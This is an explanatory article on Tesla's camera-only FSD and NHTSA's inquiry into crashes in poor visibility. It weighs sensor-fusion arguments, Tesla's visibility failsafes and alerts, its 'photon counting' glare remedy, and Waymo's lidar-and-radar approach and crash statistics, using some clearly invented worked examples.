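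Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, accepts part of Tesla's argument. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) quotes him as saying that cameras alone were "a very reasonable way to go" for matching human performance or building a driver-assistance product. But he said a driverless car has to be much safer than a person, and that with weak sensing, safety gains level off too early. Waymo has an interest in this argument because its cars carry lidar and radar, and Electrek's account includes no measurements of where the gains level off.

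FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance product, so Dolgov's concession seems to cover it. But low sun or fog can obscure the road for the supervising driver and the cameras at the same time, as may have happened in Arizona.

People also crash in glare and fog, so human driving is poor evidence that sight is enough in those conditions. A driver can lower a visor or lean to one side, while a camera behind the windscreen is fixed in place. On the other hand, Tesla's eight cameras cover every direction at once.

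The claim that cameras supply enough information is true for most driving, but not when the sun saturates the pixels, because the information is then missing from the image. Fog is less clear-cut, since trained software can recover a lot from faint contrast. Elluswamy showed a clip of FSD in dense fog and commented, "No problem," but one successful drive is little evidence of how often the software fails.

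Tesla's robotaxis have a related difficulty at night. When the company extended its Austin service from 10 pm to 11 pm in October 2026, Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, pointed out that lidar needs neither light nor contrast. He said the same of radar, but that is less convincing for kittens, because even people show up weakly on it.

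Tesla has also had to admit that its older cameras aren't good enough. In January, Elluswamy said all of Tesla's cars had the sensors and computers they needed for autonomous driving. But on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, quoted in the forum post *Tesla Q1 Earnings*, Tesla said that cars with Hardware 3, an older onboard computer, could not achieve unsupervised FSD. Upgrading them means replacing the cameras as well as the computer, so the sensors matter at least somewhat, even in Tesla's plans.

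### When the sensors disagree

In August 2025, Uber's chief executive said that a combination of cameras, radar and lidar was probably the right solution. Musk replied, according to Teslarati, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He argued that this ambiguity adds risk, and said Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer.

Conflict between radar and cameras is a real problem, and a car without radar avoids it. When the radar indicates a stationary object and the cameras show an empty road, the software has to risk either braking for nothing or ignoring a real obstacle.

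Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, replied that the issue "isn't a binary disagreement between two sensors", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025). Every sensor has a margin of error, and combining several can produce a better estimate than any one of them. The Kalman filter, a common tool for this, predicts where an object should be, then corrects the prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to the more reliable sensor.

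In an invented example of the weighting step, the cameras put a car 64 metres away, with a typical error of 3 metres, and the radar puts it 60 metres away, with a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the square of each error, so the radar gets nine times the weight of the cameras. The combined estimate is 60.4 metres, with a typical error of 0.95 metres, slightly better than the radar alone. If fog raises the cameras' error to 10 metres, the radar gets a hundred times their weight, but the estimate still uses both sensors, so neither "wins" in Musk's sense.

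Averaging doesn't work as well when the sensors disagree about whether an object is there, because it either is or isn't. The software has to judge how likely each sensor is to miss an object or falsely detect one in the current conditions, and it will judge badly if it treats a blinded camera as working. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, an obscured camera worsened the performance of a system that also had lidar and radar until the researchers trained the software to discount the camera. Musk is right that bad sensor fusion can be worse than none, as Electrek's article concedes.

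According to Electrek, Dolgov explained that a separate neural network processes each type of sensor data and Waymo's software then fuses the results into a single view. "They're not backups to each other," he said of the sensors. The software therefore doesn't choose between separate results from each sensor.

Elluswamy's own description of FSD weakens the objection further. He opposes dividing driving software into modules because information gets lost between them. Tesla instead uses one large network that takes in camera video, speed, steering, sound and navigation data and learns how to use them. In principle, radar could be another input, and the network could learn from examples when to rely on it. The network already has to reconcile video from eight cameras, some with overlapping views.

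An extra input does add engineering work. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of driving gives the network about two billion tokens (units of data), which it has to turn into just two outputs, steering and acceleration. With so much input, a network can learn false connections, and radar would add more of them to rule out. But this extra work is a much weaker argument than the claim that radar makes cars less safe.

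### What a second sensor adds, in numbers

Suppose cameras miss 1 hazard in 1,000 and radar misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss 1 hazard in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01). Adding radar would therefore cut missed hazards by a factor of 100, even though radar alone misses ten times as many as the cameras.

Now suppose the cameras also cause one false alarm every 10,000 miles and the radar causes ten. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports a hazard will have about eleven. If it brakes only when both report a hazard, the false alarms almost disappear, but the car misses any hazard that either sensor misses.

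A better rule is for the car to rely on the cameras in clear air and let the radar trigger braking by itself only in fog. Suppose that fog covers 1% of the miles and contains 1% of the hazards, and that all the cameras' misses happen there. The cameras then miss 1 in 10 of the hazards in fog.

| Rule for braking | Hazards missed | False alarms per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
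| Either sensor | 1 in 100,000 | About 11 |
| Both sensors | About 11 in 1,000 | Almost none |
| Cameras in clear air, either sensor in fog | 1 in 100,000 | About 1.1 |

The second row supports Tesla's complaint about radar. Drivers would not tolerate eleven times as much unnecessary braking, and some of it would be dangerous. The last row supports keeping radar, since that setup removes nearly all the misses and raises false alarms by only a tenth.

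Real sensors are less independent than this. Wet snow can cover the radar and the cameras together, and a pedestrian in dark clothing at night is hard for both to detect. If both sensors miss just 1 hazard in 10,000 for a shared reason, the combined system misses about 1 in 9,200 instead of 1 in 100,000. That makes it about nine times better than cameras alone, rather than a hundred times better.

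The last rule also works only if the software can tell fog from clear air. If it can't, the car keeps relying on its cameras and misses 1 in 10 hazards in the fog. A car with radar therefore needs a working degradation detection system too. A failure of that system may be less dangerous, though, if the car also slows down for strong radar echoes that the cameras can't confirm.

### Signal, noise and better radar

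Musk gave a more technical reason in an April 2021 post quoted by Teslarati. He described sensors as streams of bits and wrote that cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more bits per second than radar or lidar. He argued that radar is worth the added complexity only if it meaningfully raises the ratio of signal to noise, or useful information to error. A month later he went further, telling Lambert in private messages that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise."

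This worry was reasonable for the radar Tesla used then, which produced a coarse picture and false alarms. As cameras improved, the radar added less useful information but still picked up false echoes.

However, counting bits is a poor way to compare sensors. Eight 5-megapixel cameras running at 36 frames a second produce 1.44 billion pixels a second, even when the sun has turned part of the image white. A radar reading of how fast the gap to a truck is closing takes only a few bytes, but in fog it may be the most useful data the car has.

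In the same private exchange, according to Electrek, Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. Lambert sent him examples of high-definition radars, and Musk did not reply to that point. Electrek reported that Waymo now uses six such radars on each car. By 2025, Musk was claiming that lidar and radar reduce safety, with no exception for high-resolution radar.

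Electrek treats the message as proof that Musk was lying in 2025, but he may instead have changed his mind. TeslaMagz quotes Musk as saying of the newer radar in some Model S and Model X cars, "it just can't compare to passive optical (cameras), so we turned it off". TeslaMagz is a minor fan site, but the remark fits what other outlets reported about the radar.

Even so, the useful comparison is between cameras with radar and cameras without it, not between cameras and radar, since nobody proposes to drive by radar alone. Tesla has not published such a comparison.

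Sterling Anderson once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now General Motors' chief product officer. He called the removal of radar a strange article of faith that ignores physics, according to 凤凰网's *通用汽车自动驾驶保留雷达，高管称纯视觉是无视物理规律* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with The Verge. Anderson knows Tesla's system first-hand, but he left long before its current software and now sells a rival system.

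Musk also argues against lidar in particular, saying that snow, rain and dust scatter its pulses. He says he knows its strengths and weaknesses because he oversaw the lidar that SpaceX's Dragon capsule uses to dock with the space station. Experiments support him on thick fog, where lidar loses range quickly. But Dolgov showed a recording from a dust storm in Phoenix in which a Waymo's camera showed almost nothing while its lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. Companies choose their best clips, as Tesla did with its drive in the fog. The case for radar is stronger than the case for lidar in the conditions NHTSA is investigating.

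### The price of sensors and the value of a large fleet

Musk said in 2019 that "LiDAR is a fool's errand" (Fortune, 2025). He called lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary". Cheap cameras let Tesla put the same equipment in every car it sells, and each car can send back examples for training. According to Elluswamy, the fleet can produce 500 years of driving data every day. Most of it is dull, so Tesla collects only the interesting parts.

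In Elluswamy's best example, a car ahead skids into a barrier. FSD started to brake before the car hit anything, apparently because it had learned from similar events that a car changing lanes doesn't move that way. A company with a few thousand cars would take much longer to record enough of these events. Elluswamy also said in June that the first version of FSD in China drove there without any Chinese training data, which suggests that the network's training carries over to unfamiliar roads.

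Lidar prices have fallen a long way since Tesla made its choice. A lidar cost as much as $75,000 in 2015 and 2016, according to 虎嗅网's *特斯拉FSD入华挑战* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. The commentary reports that lidar is now standard on small Chinese cars that sell for 80,000 to 90,000 yuan, roughly $11,000 to $13,000. Uber's chief executive put the price of a solid-state lidar, which has no spinning parts, at $500 in 2025.

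Contrary Research (2025) estimated that Tesla's whole sensor set costs $400, so adding even a $500 lidar would more than double that cost, though $500 is still a small part of a new car's price. The cost argument is weaker for radar, which Anderson says was already so cheap that Tesla had no need to remove it.

A robotaxi needs far more equipment than one cheap lidar. Waymo (2026) says it simplified its sixth-generation sensors to reduce costs, and Dolgov warned against relying on today's prices. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo car will soon cost around $60,000, which by its estimate is about $20,000 more than Tesla's. Waymo has not confirmed the $60,000 figure. An extra $20,000 may be tolerable for a car that carries paying passengers all day, but a private buyer would notice it.

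The data argument is better than the price argument, but it isn't a reason to leave out radar, because a car with radar records the same camera video as a car without it. Tesla's 2016 plan for reducing false alarms even relied on the fleet to collect radar data.

A large fleet also helps less with poor visibility than with skidding cars. Tesla has to find the useful clips before it can train on them. If the software doesn't recognise that glare has degraded its view, it may not mark the clip as interesting, and Tesla has already told NHTSA that limits in its labelling made FSD crashes hard to identify. The fleet certainly drives through a lot of fog, but there is no public information on whether Tesla collects the right parts of those drives.

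Lidars for the 3.2 million cars under investigation would cost $1.6 billion at $500 each, not including installation. According to 虎嗅网's commentary, adding other sensors would also make Tesla's existing data worthless and force it to restart training. That seems exaggerated, because the old video could still train the camera part of the network, but Tesla would have to collect new radar or lidar data to go with it.

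### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla's most direct answer to its critics is that the cars already work. In June 2026, Elluswamy said that over more than 10 billion miles, driving with FSD had been twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on, and that the advantage held on both highways and city roads. If so, the crashes avoided would seem to matter more than arguments about what cameras can't do.

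Other people at Tesla have made much stronger safety claims. The company's finance chief reportedly called a car on FSD "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and Musk showed a chart claiming "85% less crashes", according to Senator Markey's office. In their June letter to NHTSA, Senators Markey and Blumenthal objected that Tesla compares different kinds of crash outcomes, measures its new cars against the whole US fleet, and relies on incomplete crash data.

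Elluswamy's figure avoids one of these problems because it compares Teslas with Teslas, but it has others. Owners choose when to switch FSD on, and they may drive manually on the hardest roads or in the worst weather. The figure also measures FSD together with a supervising human, who prevents some of the crashes that the software would have caused.

The senators also questioned Tesla's practice of attributing a crash to FSD only if the software was on in the five seconds before it. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses a 30-second window. If FSD disengaged in fog and the driver took over but hit a stopped truck eight seconds later, Tesla would count that as a crash in manual driving.

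By contrast, Electrek calculates that Tesla's small robotaxi fleet crashes about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. Like the previous figure, this isn't a fair test of cameras. The robotaxis run different software and drive mostly in city traffic, and robotaxi companies have to report minor bumps that ordinary drivers often don't.

Tesla does not break its statistics down by visibility, which is their biggest gap for NHTSA's investigation. The next table uses invented crash rates per million miles and assumes that 1% of miles are driven in glare, fog or dust.

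| | Clear conditions | Poor visibility | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.03 |
| FSD | 0.4 | 10.0 | 0.50 |

In this example, FSD is twice as safe as human drivers overall, as Elluswamy claims, but two and a half times as dangerous in poor visibility. The real rates may be very different, and FSD may be safer in fog too. Tesla's published average is consistent with either possibility. It also compares FSD with human drivers, not with the same software plus radar, so even a perfectly accurate average could not show that removing radar made the cars safer.

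## Tesla's visibility warning and its remedy for glare

Tesla argues that cameras are enough, but when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, it also sent its cars software to detect a degraded camera view and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this software fails. Tesla has since worked on an update to the warning and on a way of handling camera data that it says prevents glare from degrading the view.

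### How software can detect a lost view

A camera in fog keeps producing images at the usual rate, and the software has to judge from those images whether they are still clear enough to drive by. In a car with radar, a strong echo from a spot where the cameras detect nothing would suggest that their view is obscured, but FSD relies on cameras alone and can't make that comparison.

Some signs of poor visibility are easy to measure. A large patch of saturated pixels suggests glare, and blurred edges suggest fog. The software can also compare how far ahead it can follow the lane markings with the distance the car needs to stop. But a single measure can mislead. In the indoor tests in Ingolstadt, contrast across the whole image was highest in daytime fog. Engineers can instead train a neural network on many images labelled as clear, foggy or glaring. Tesla seems to have done this, since NHTSA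 asks about the training data.

A single flagged image is not enough reason to warn the driver. Suppose the software checks 36 images a second and wrongly flags 1 clear image in 100. It will then raise a false flag about every three seconds. If the errors are random, requiring 18 flagged images in a row removes practically all of these false alarms and delays the warning by half a second, or about 15 metres at 65 mph. But real errors tend to persist. The software may misclassify every image for as long as a white truck fills the view, so engineers need either a longer wait or a better classifier. In a sudden dust cloud, a longer wait may leave the driver no time to react.

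The car can then alert the driver, slow down, or hand over control. An alert helps only if the driver reacts to it. Slowing down gives the driver more time whether or not they react, but unexpected braking on a highway can cause a rear-end collision. Handing over control makes sense if the driver can see better than the cameras, which may not be true in fog or low sun. It also requires the most from the driver when visibility is worst. A careful design would therefore alert the driver and slow down early, as visibility worsens, and hand over control last.

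### The two "failsafes"

Little about Tesla's own design is public. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA named two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asked the same questions about each, treating both as classifiers, programs that sort images into categories. It asked how many examples Tesla used to train and test each one, how many of those showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and when Tesla added more. It also requested the counts of correct and incorrect results, the cutoff for triggering the failsafe, and ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers it.

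"Legacy" presumably marks the older of the two. In machine learning, a ranker puts examples in order instead of sorting them into categories. This is a guess from the name, but the newer software may score how bad a view is and trigger the alert when the score passes a cutoff. That would be sensible, because people agree more easily on which of two foggy images is worse than on whether one image is too foggy to drive by.

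The Ranker is probably the update that Tesla began to develop on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal Arizona crash. NHTSA asks whether each crashed car had the Ranker installed, which suggests that some cars got it later than others. Tesla probably developed the update in response to the crash, since NHTSA referred to "updates made in response to known subject crashes" in the document that closed the preliminary evaluation. The update does not prove a defect, because a carmaker ought to improve its software after a crash. But it raises the question of how much Tesla had improved the warning in the three years before. NHTSA's request for the dates on which Tesla expanded or changed its data should help to answer that.

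Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This could mean that the driver would have been alerted earlier, the car would have slowed down, or the crash would not have happened. NHTSA has not published Tesla's reasoning, and it is unclear why the update would not have affected the other six. The newer software might also have missed the fog or glare, or detected it too late to matter.

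Three out of nine is also a poor measure of how good the update is. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 70%. But they are on the list because the old system seems to have failed in them, so they are harder than average, and the update could do much better across all the fog and glare that cars encounter. On the other hand, Tesla knew what had gone wrong in these crashes when it assessed the update, or even when it designed it, and software often does better on cases its designers have studied than on new ones.

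### The alert that lost its chime

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on the driver's ability to recognise that they need to step in.

Judging by its name, the alert appears while FSD is still driving, but less well than usual. It seems to be different from the alert with a chime that the driver gets when FSD disengages. Owners can read about the risk from sun and fog in the manual, but the first sign of it on the road may be a silent yellow message.

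There is a reasonable case for a quieter alert. Drivers would have learned to ignore the red alert with the chime if it often appeared on clear roads. Tesla may also have wanted to keep the loudest signal for when the driver has to take over immediately.

But a silent message works only if the driver looks at it. The Model 3 and Model Y have no display behind the steering wheel, so the driver has to glance at the screen in the middle of the dashboard. A driver who is watching the road, as Tesla requires, may not notice the message for several seconds, and one who is looking out of the side window, and so needs the alert most, will miss it altogether. A chime alerts drivers wherever they are looking.

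Tesla was also planning to require less attention from drivers. In April 2025, Musk said that the car was "very insistent" about attention to the road and that Tesla would relax this a little "every few weeks or every month", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. Drivers depend more on the alert when they watch the road less closely.

NHTSA gives only the year of the change, so which of the nine crashes came before it is unclear. The logs should show this. For each crash, NHTSA asks Tesla to sort the visibility alerts into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". The last kind would presumably be alerts that the car recorded without showing them to the driver. If any of the crashed cars recorded such an alert, the software would have detected the problem without warning the driver, which would be harder to defend than failing to detect fog.

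### False alarms and missed fog

Tuning a warning to give fewer false alarms can make it miss more fog, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group of cars drives for 1,000,000 minutes with FSD on, and visibility is poor in 10,000 of them. If Tesla sets the detector to a sensitive threshold, it catches 90% of the poor minutes and gives a false alert in 2% of the clear ones. With a strict threshold, the same detector catches 70% and gives a false alert in 0.5%.

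| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Poor minutes caught | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Poor minutes missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| False alerts | 19,800 | 4,950 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 31% | 59% |
| Clear driving per false alert | 50 minutes | 200 minutes |

The sensitive detector correctly classifies about 98% of clear minutes but still gives more than two false alerts for every correct one. Clear minutes are 99 times as common as minutes of poor visibility, so even a small error rate produces many false alerts. A driver with a 50-minute daily commute in clear weather would get a false alert about once a day. With the strict threshold, false alerts would come about once every four days, but the software would miss three times as much fog and glare.

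Which threshold is safer depends on how drivers respond to alerts. If they react to every alert, the sensitive threshold is better. But suppose they learn that most of its alerts are false and react to only 60% of them, whereas they react to 90% of the alerts from the strict detector. They then react in 5,400 minutes of poor visibility with the sensitive detector and 6,300 with the strict one. With these numbers, the sensitive threshold is better only if drivers react to more than 70% of its alerts. A carmaker that wants to cut false alarms may therefore be trying to improve safety as well as comfort, but it needs data on how drivers respond.

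NHTSA's questions about false alarms cover software released since April 2023, seven months before the fatal crash. Tesla's answer should therefore show whether it had made the system less sensitive before the crash. NHTSA also asks how Tesla reduced the false alarms, and gives "threshold tuning", "dataset expansion" and "improved labeling" as examples. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, as in the table. More or better training data can reduce both, for example by teaching the software to distinguish a white truck from fog.

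NHTSA could use the counts of correct and incorrect results to fill in the table with real numbers, as long as it also knows what Tesla tested on. The sensitive detector's alerts are correct 98% of the time if half of the test images show fog or glare, but only 31% of the time on the road in the example, where 1% of minutes have poor visibility. Results from an evenly mixed test set would therefore make the warning look far less annoying than drivers find it.

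Tesla could use two thresholds, showing a silent yellow notice at the sensitive one, and slowing the car and sounding a chime at the strict one. In the example, drivers would hear 11,950 chimes and get another 16,850 silent notices, of which 2,000 would be correct. Removing the chime matters less if Tesla's yellow alert is the first step in a system like this, but it is hard to justify if that alert is the only one before FSD disengages.

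### What "direct photon counting" can do about glare

A better camera image would reduce the need for a warning. On the April 2025 earnings call, Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked Musk how Tesla would deal with sun glare, fog and dust, since glare "kind of blinds the camera". Musk answered that glare does not blind the camera, because Tesla uses "direct photon count".

The name seems to overstate the method. A camera converts the charge in each pixel into a number, and an image signal processor turns these raw numbers into a picture for people to look at. The processor fills in the colours, smooths out noise and compresses the range of brightness to fit what a screen can show. According to Rev, Musk said that this processing adds noise and makes an image look washed out when the camera points at the sun. Tesla's "breakthrough" was to bypass the processor and use the raw data. Some specialised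 sensors do count single photons, but nothing in Musk's account suggests that Tesla uses them.

Raw data can preserve differences that processing removes. Suppose a camera records 4,096 levels of brightness and the processor reduces them to 256, so that 16 raw levels become one. The shaded back of a truck has a raw value of 36, and the road next to it has a value of 44. Both become level 2 in the processed picture, so the truck's edge disappears. Software that gets the raw values can still use the difference of 8. Real processors usually reserve more levels for the dark parts of a picture, so they lose less than this, but the loss would matter when the sun is low behind a truck.

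Bypassing the processor cannot undo other effects of glare, which occur before processing. Saturated pixels contain no detail in the raw data either. Stray light inside the lens is a partial exception, because the raw data still contain the difference in brightness between objects, but with more noise. Suppose one pixel collects 100 photons from a car and its neighbour collects 120 from the road. Photons arrive at random, and their number typically varies by about its square root, here about 10, so the difference of 20 is about twice the noise. If stray light adds 400 photons to each pixel, the difference is still 20, but the noise rises to about 22 and exceeds it.

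Software can recover the difference by averaging over 25 pixels, which reduces the noise to about 4.5. This works for a truck that covers thousands of pixels, but much less well for a distant pedestrian who covers a few dozen, because averaging blurs the outline.

Tesla's method should help in moderate glare and with large objects, but it cannot fully protect a camera from the sun's glare. Musk's claim that the car can drive "pretty much straight at the sun" is too strong unless Tesla also has a way to keep the important pixels from saturating. Tesla has published no tests showing how much the method helps. NHTSA has asked for such tests and for Tesla's view on whether the method would have improved detection in each of the nine crashes.

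Musk's explanation also affects how to interpret crash footage. The video is made for people to watch, so if a car used raw data, its software may have had more information than the washed-out footage suggests. It is not publicly known whether the Model Y in Arizona was using raw data in November 2023. Musk said in April 2025 only that the breakthrough had come "some time ago".

Photon counting, the glare remedy, could weaken the warning. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the failsafes' thresholds because of it. Engineers who believe that glare no longer degrades the cameras' view have a good reason to make the glare warning less sensitive. This would remove only false alarms if they are right, but if they are too optimistic, drivers would get no warning in glare that the cameras still can't handle. A classifier trained on processed images may also misjudge raw ones until engineers retrain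 it.

### Why raw data helps less in fog

Fog reduces contrast before light reaches the lens. Raw data can help the software use the contrast that remains, because 4,096 brightness levels preserve small differences better than 256. But this extends the camera's range only modestly, because contrast falls exponentially with distance.

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, contrast halves about every 18 metres. A system that can work with half as much contrast detects the same car only 18 metres farther away, a distance that a Tesla at 65 mph covers in 0.6 seconds. Working with a tenth of the contrast would gain 59 metres. If the visibility is 50 metres, both gains are half as large. At some distance, the remaining contrast drops below the random noise in the light itself, and more precise pixel values no longer help.

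Musk made a much weaker claim about fog than about glare. He said the cars can see in fog about as well as people, or "probably slightly better". That may well be true, but people crash in fog too, so it isn't an argument against a warning. Langan had also asked about dust, which Musk didn't mention in his answer.

### Which cars can get the remedy

A year later, another question from Wells Fargo showed how little Tesla had explained. On the April 2026 earnings call, the bank's analyst pointed out that NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed its glare solution or in how many cars. He asked whether the solution required new cameras and whether every car had received it (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*).

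Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president for vehicle engineering, replied that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and that NHTSA's filing was about "older vehicles". He did not say how the new cameras differed, which models had them, or whether photon counting required them. A year earlier, Musk had described photon counting as a finished breakthrough, so it must have worked with some earlier cameras. The new ones may just be better in glare, for instance because their pixels hold more charge before saturating.

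Moravy's reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because if Tesla changed the cameras only months before April 2026, nearly all of the 3.2 million cars under investigation are "older vehicles". NHTSA's list runs up to model year 2026, so it may include some cars with the new cameras.

The analyst may have slightly misread NHTSA, through no fault of his own. The agency's two documents from March 2026 contain the same sentence about not knowing when Tesla deployed "the update". That sentence follows a description of the new warning software in the document opening the engineering analysis, and the passage on photon counting in the one closing the preliminary evaluation. Most likely, the agency did not know the deployment dates for both.

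The cars also have different computers. Tesla began fitting Hardware 3 in 2019 and Hardware 4, which it also calls AI4, in 2023. According to Alvarez, Musk said that Hardware 3 has an eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. A neural network has to read its stored values from memory repeatedly as it runs, so low bandwidth limits how large the network can be. Musk gave this as the reason Hardware 3 cannot run unsupervised FSD. It could also limit what those cars can do with raw images, although Tesla has not said so.

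For Hardware 3 cars, Tesla planned to release a "distilled" form of FSD V14 at the end of June 2026. In distillation, engineers train a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The smaller network usually keeps most of the larger one's ability, but it may lose more in situations that were rare in its training, possibly including thick fog. Tesla has not disclosed whether the distilled version has the newer visibility warning.

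Besides replacing the computer and cameras in these cars, Tesla offers owners who bought FSD a discounted trade-in. Musk said the replacement is "extremely slow" when done at a service centre, and that Tesla would need small factories in large cities to do it efficiently. He offered the replacement so that the cars could drive unsupervised, not to fix glare, but a glare remedy for older cars could involve similar work if it needed new cameras. A better warning would be far cheaper because Tesla could send it over the air.

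Hardware 4 will not be the last version either. Electrek (2025) argued in October that Tesla was already nearing Hardware 4's limits, and Musk has since announced a revision with twice the memory for around mid-2027. NHTSA has asked which hardware and FSD versions use photon counting, which others could, and how well it works on each. It has also asked for the hardware version of every car as of 1 June 2026. The answers would show how many cars can't use the glare remedy.

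### Dirty windscreens and FSD V15

On the same April 2026 call, Ashok Elluswamy said that recent versions of FSD are not available if residue or something similar obscures a camera's view, a change that does affect the warning. Musk added that owners have to clean the inside of the windscreen, which the wipers can't reach.

This is a useful step against glare, but dirt is an easier problem than fog. Dirt stays in the same place in every image, so the software has time to detect it and can stay off if it does so before the car moves. Fog and dust clouds appear when the car is already at speed. Tesla's release notes for version 13.2.1, from December 2024, also mentioned improvements to camera cleaning and the handling of blocked cameras, and NHTSA wants to know how these relate to the alleged defect.

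Tesla began releasing FSD V15 on 21 November 2026, according to Faisal's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (2026). Tesla trained its new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a description of the road, on millions of internet videos. Nedelea reported that V15 should choose more appropriate speeds in bad weather and avoid deep standing water. A Chinese-language repost of Tesla's announcement, 纯电星球News' *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (2026), describes the speed control in bad weather as "more natural" and lists better detection of standing water.

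Slower driving in fog would be an improvement because it shortens the stopping distance whether or not the driver notices anything. The network could learn to slow down by imitating people who do so in fog, without separately labeling the scene as foggy, so a car might slow down and still not warn its driver. None of the reported changes concerns the visibility alert, so V15 may reduce the danger without removing the defect that NHTSA alleges.

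Tesla also claims that V15 handles safety-critical situations 25 times better, measured by how often a driver has to make a critical intervention. Tesla has not published the starting rate. Faisal cites Electrek's estimate of about 50,000 miles between critical interventions for V15, which would put the previous version at about 2,000. Like Tesla's other safety figures, the 25-fold improvement isn't broken down by visibility. It also depends on drivers noticing that they need to intervene, and in fog they may notice too late or not at all.

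Few drivers could test any of this by late November. Schock (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD v15 startet* that the first release went only to Model Y cars built since late 2025 in the US and Canada, and that Tesla planned a wider release for December. Almost all the cars NHTSA is investigating still ran earlier software.

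## Rivals that use lidar and radar, and some that dropped lidar

While Tesla tries to get more out of its cameras, most of its rivals still pair cameras with radar, and some add lidar. Waymo's robotaxis use all three. They have no driver to take over in fog, so Waymo has had to decide what the car should do when its sensors reach their limits.

### Waymo's sensors

Waymo's newest cars, the sixth generation, carry 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones, according to Waymo (2024). The sensors' fields of view overlap all around the car and reach up to 500 metres. These cars began driving without anyone at the wheel in February 2026, though many fifth-generation cars are still in service.

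Waymo's fifth-generation system had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. So Waymo removed more than half of the cameras but only one lidar, and it kept all six radars. Waymo is improving its cameras as well as backing them up with lidar and radar. The new main camera has 17 megapixels and, according to Waymo, a wider dynamic range than other car cameras, which should help in glare.

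When Waymo (2020) introduced its fifth-generation driving system, it said that lidar helps the car detect objects, cameras help it understand its surroundings, and radar measures speed even in rain, fog and snow. Waymo's imaging radar covers the area all around the car, so Musk's complaints about noisy radar apply less to it than to Tesla's old forward-facing radar.

### What a Waymo does in bad weather

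A car with cameras, lidar and radar has more ways to detect fog than a car with cameras alone. Its software can compare the sensors' readings, and lidar reflections from nearby droplets are a sign of fog. In 2021, Waymo described how its cars in San Francisco could use their sensors to estimate visibility and map the city's fog.

A robotaxi can slow down as visibility gets worse. If conditions exceed what Waymo has approved the car to drive in, such as in a sudden snowstorm, Waymo's safety documents call for the car to stop somewhere safe and wait. Stopping is also risky, because in fog a driver behind it may not see the stationary car in time. Not starting the trip is safer, and Waymo can suspend service in a whole region, as it did in the San Francisco Bay Area during a flash flood warning in December 2025.

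Waymo doesn't appear to have published the visibility at which its cars slow down or stop, or how often they misjudge fog. Outsiders therefore know little more about how well its cars detect poor visibility than about how well Tesla's do. But a mistake should matter less in a Waymo, because the car can fall back on its radar. Waymo also decides for the whole fleet whether to drive in bad weather, whereas each FSD owner makes that decision alone.

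### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest safety comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

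More detailed figures run to March 2026 and cover 220.6 million miles. The rates in the table are crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes. At the human rate, there would have been about 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

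Waymo counts its own crashes from Standing General Order reports and calculates the human rates from police records and mileage data for the same areas. It leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for the other two types of crash.

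This is Waymo's study of its own product, but it uses public crash reports that others can check, and Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The main result is probably sound for city streets in ordinary weather.

It is less informative about bad weather. The five areas get little snow, although Waymo designed the sixth generation partly for places with extreme winters. Waymo can suspend service in a storm, while the human rates include people who drove through it, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from staying off the road. The published figures are broken down by city and type of crash but not by visibility, though Waymo may have enough data to do that. If 1% of its miles were in glare, fog or dust, that would be 2.7 million miles, in which human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes even at their average rate.

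The comparison also can't show how much of the safety comes from lidar and radar, because Waymo uses detailed maps, limits where its cars go and maintains them itself. Isolating the effect of the sensors would require comparing the same cars with and without them. Waymo's record is strong evidence that cars with cameras, lidar and radar can be much safer than human drivers, but it is only weak evidence that camera-only cars could not be.

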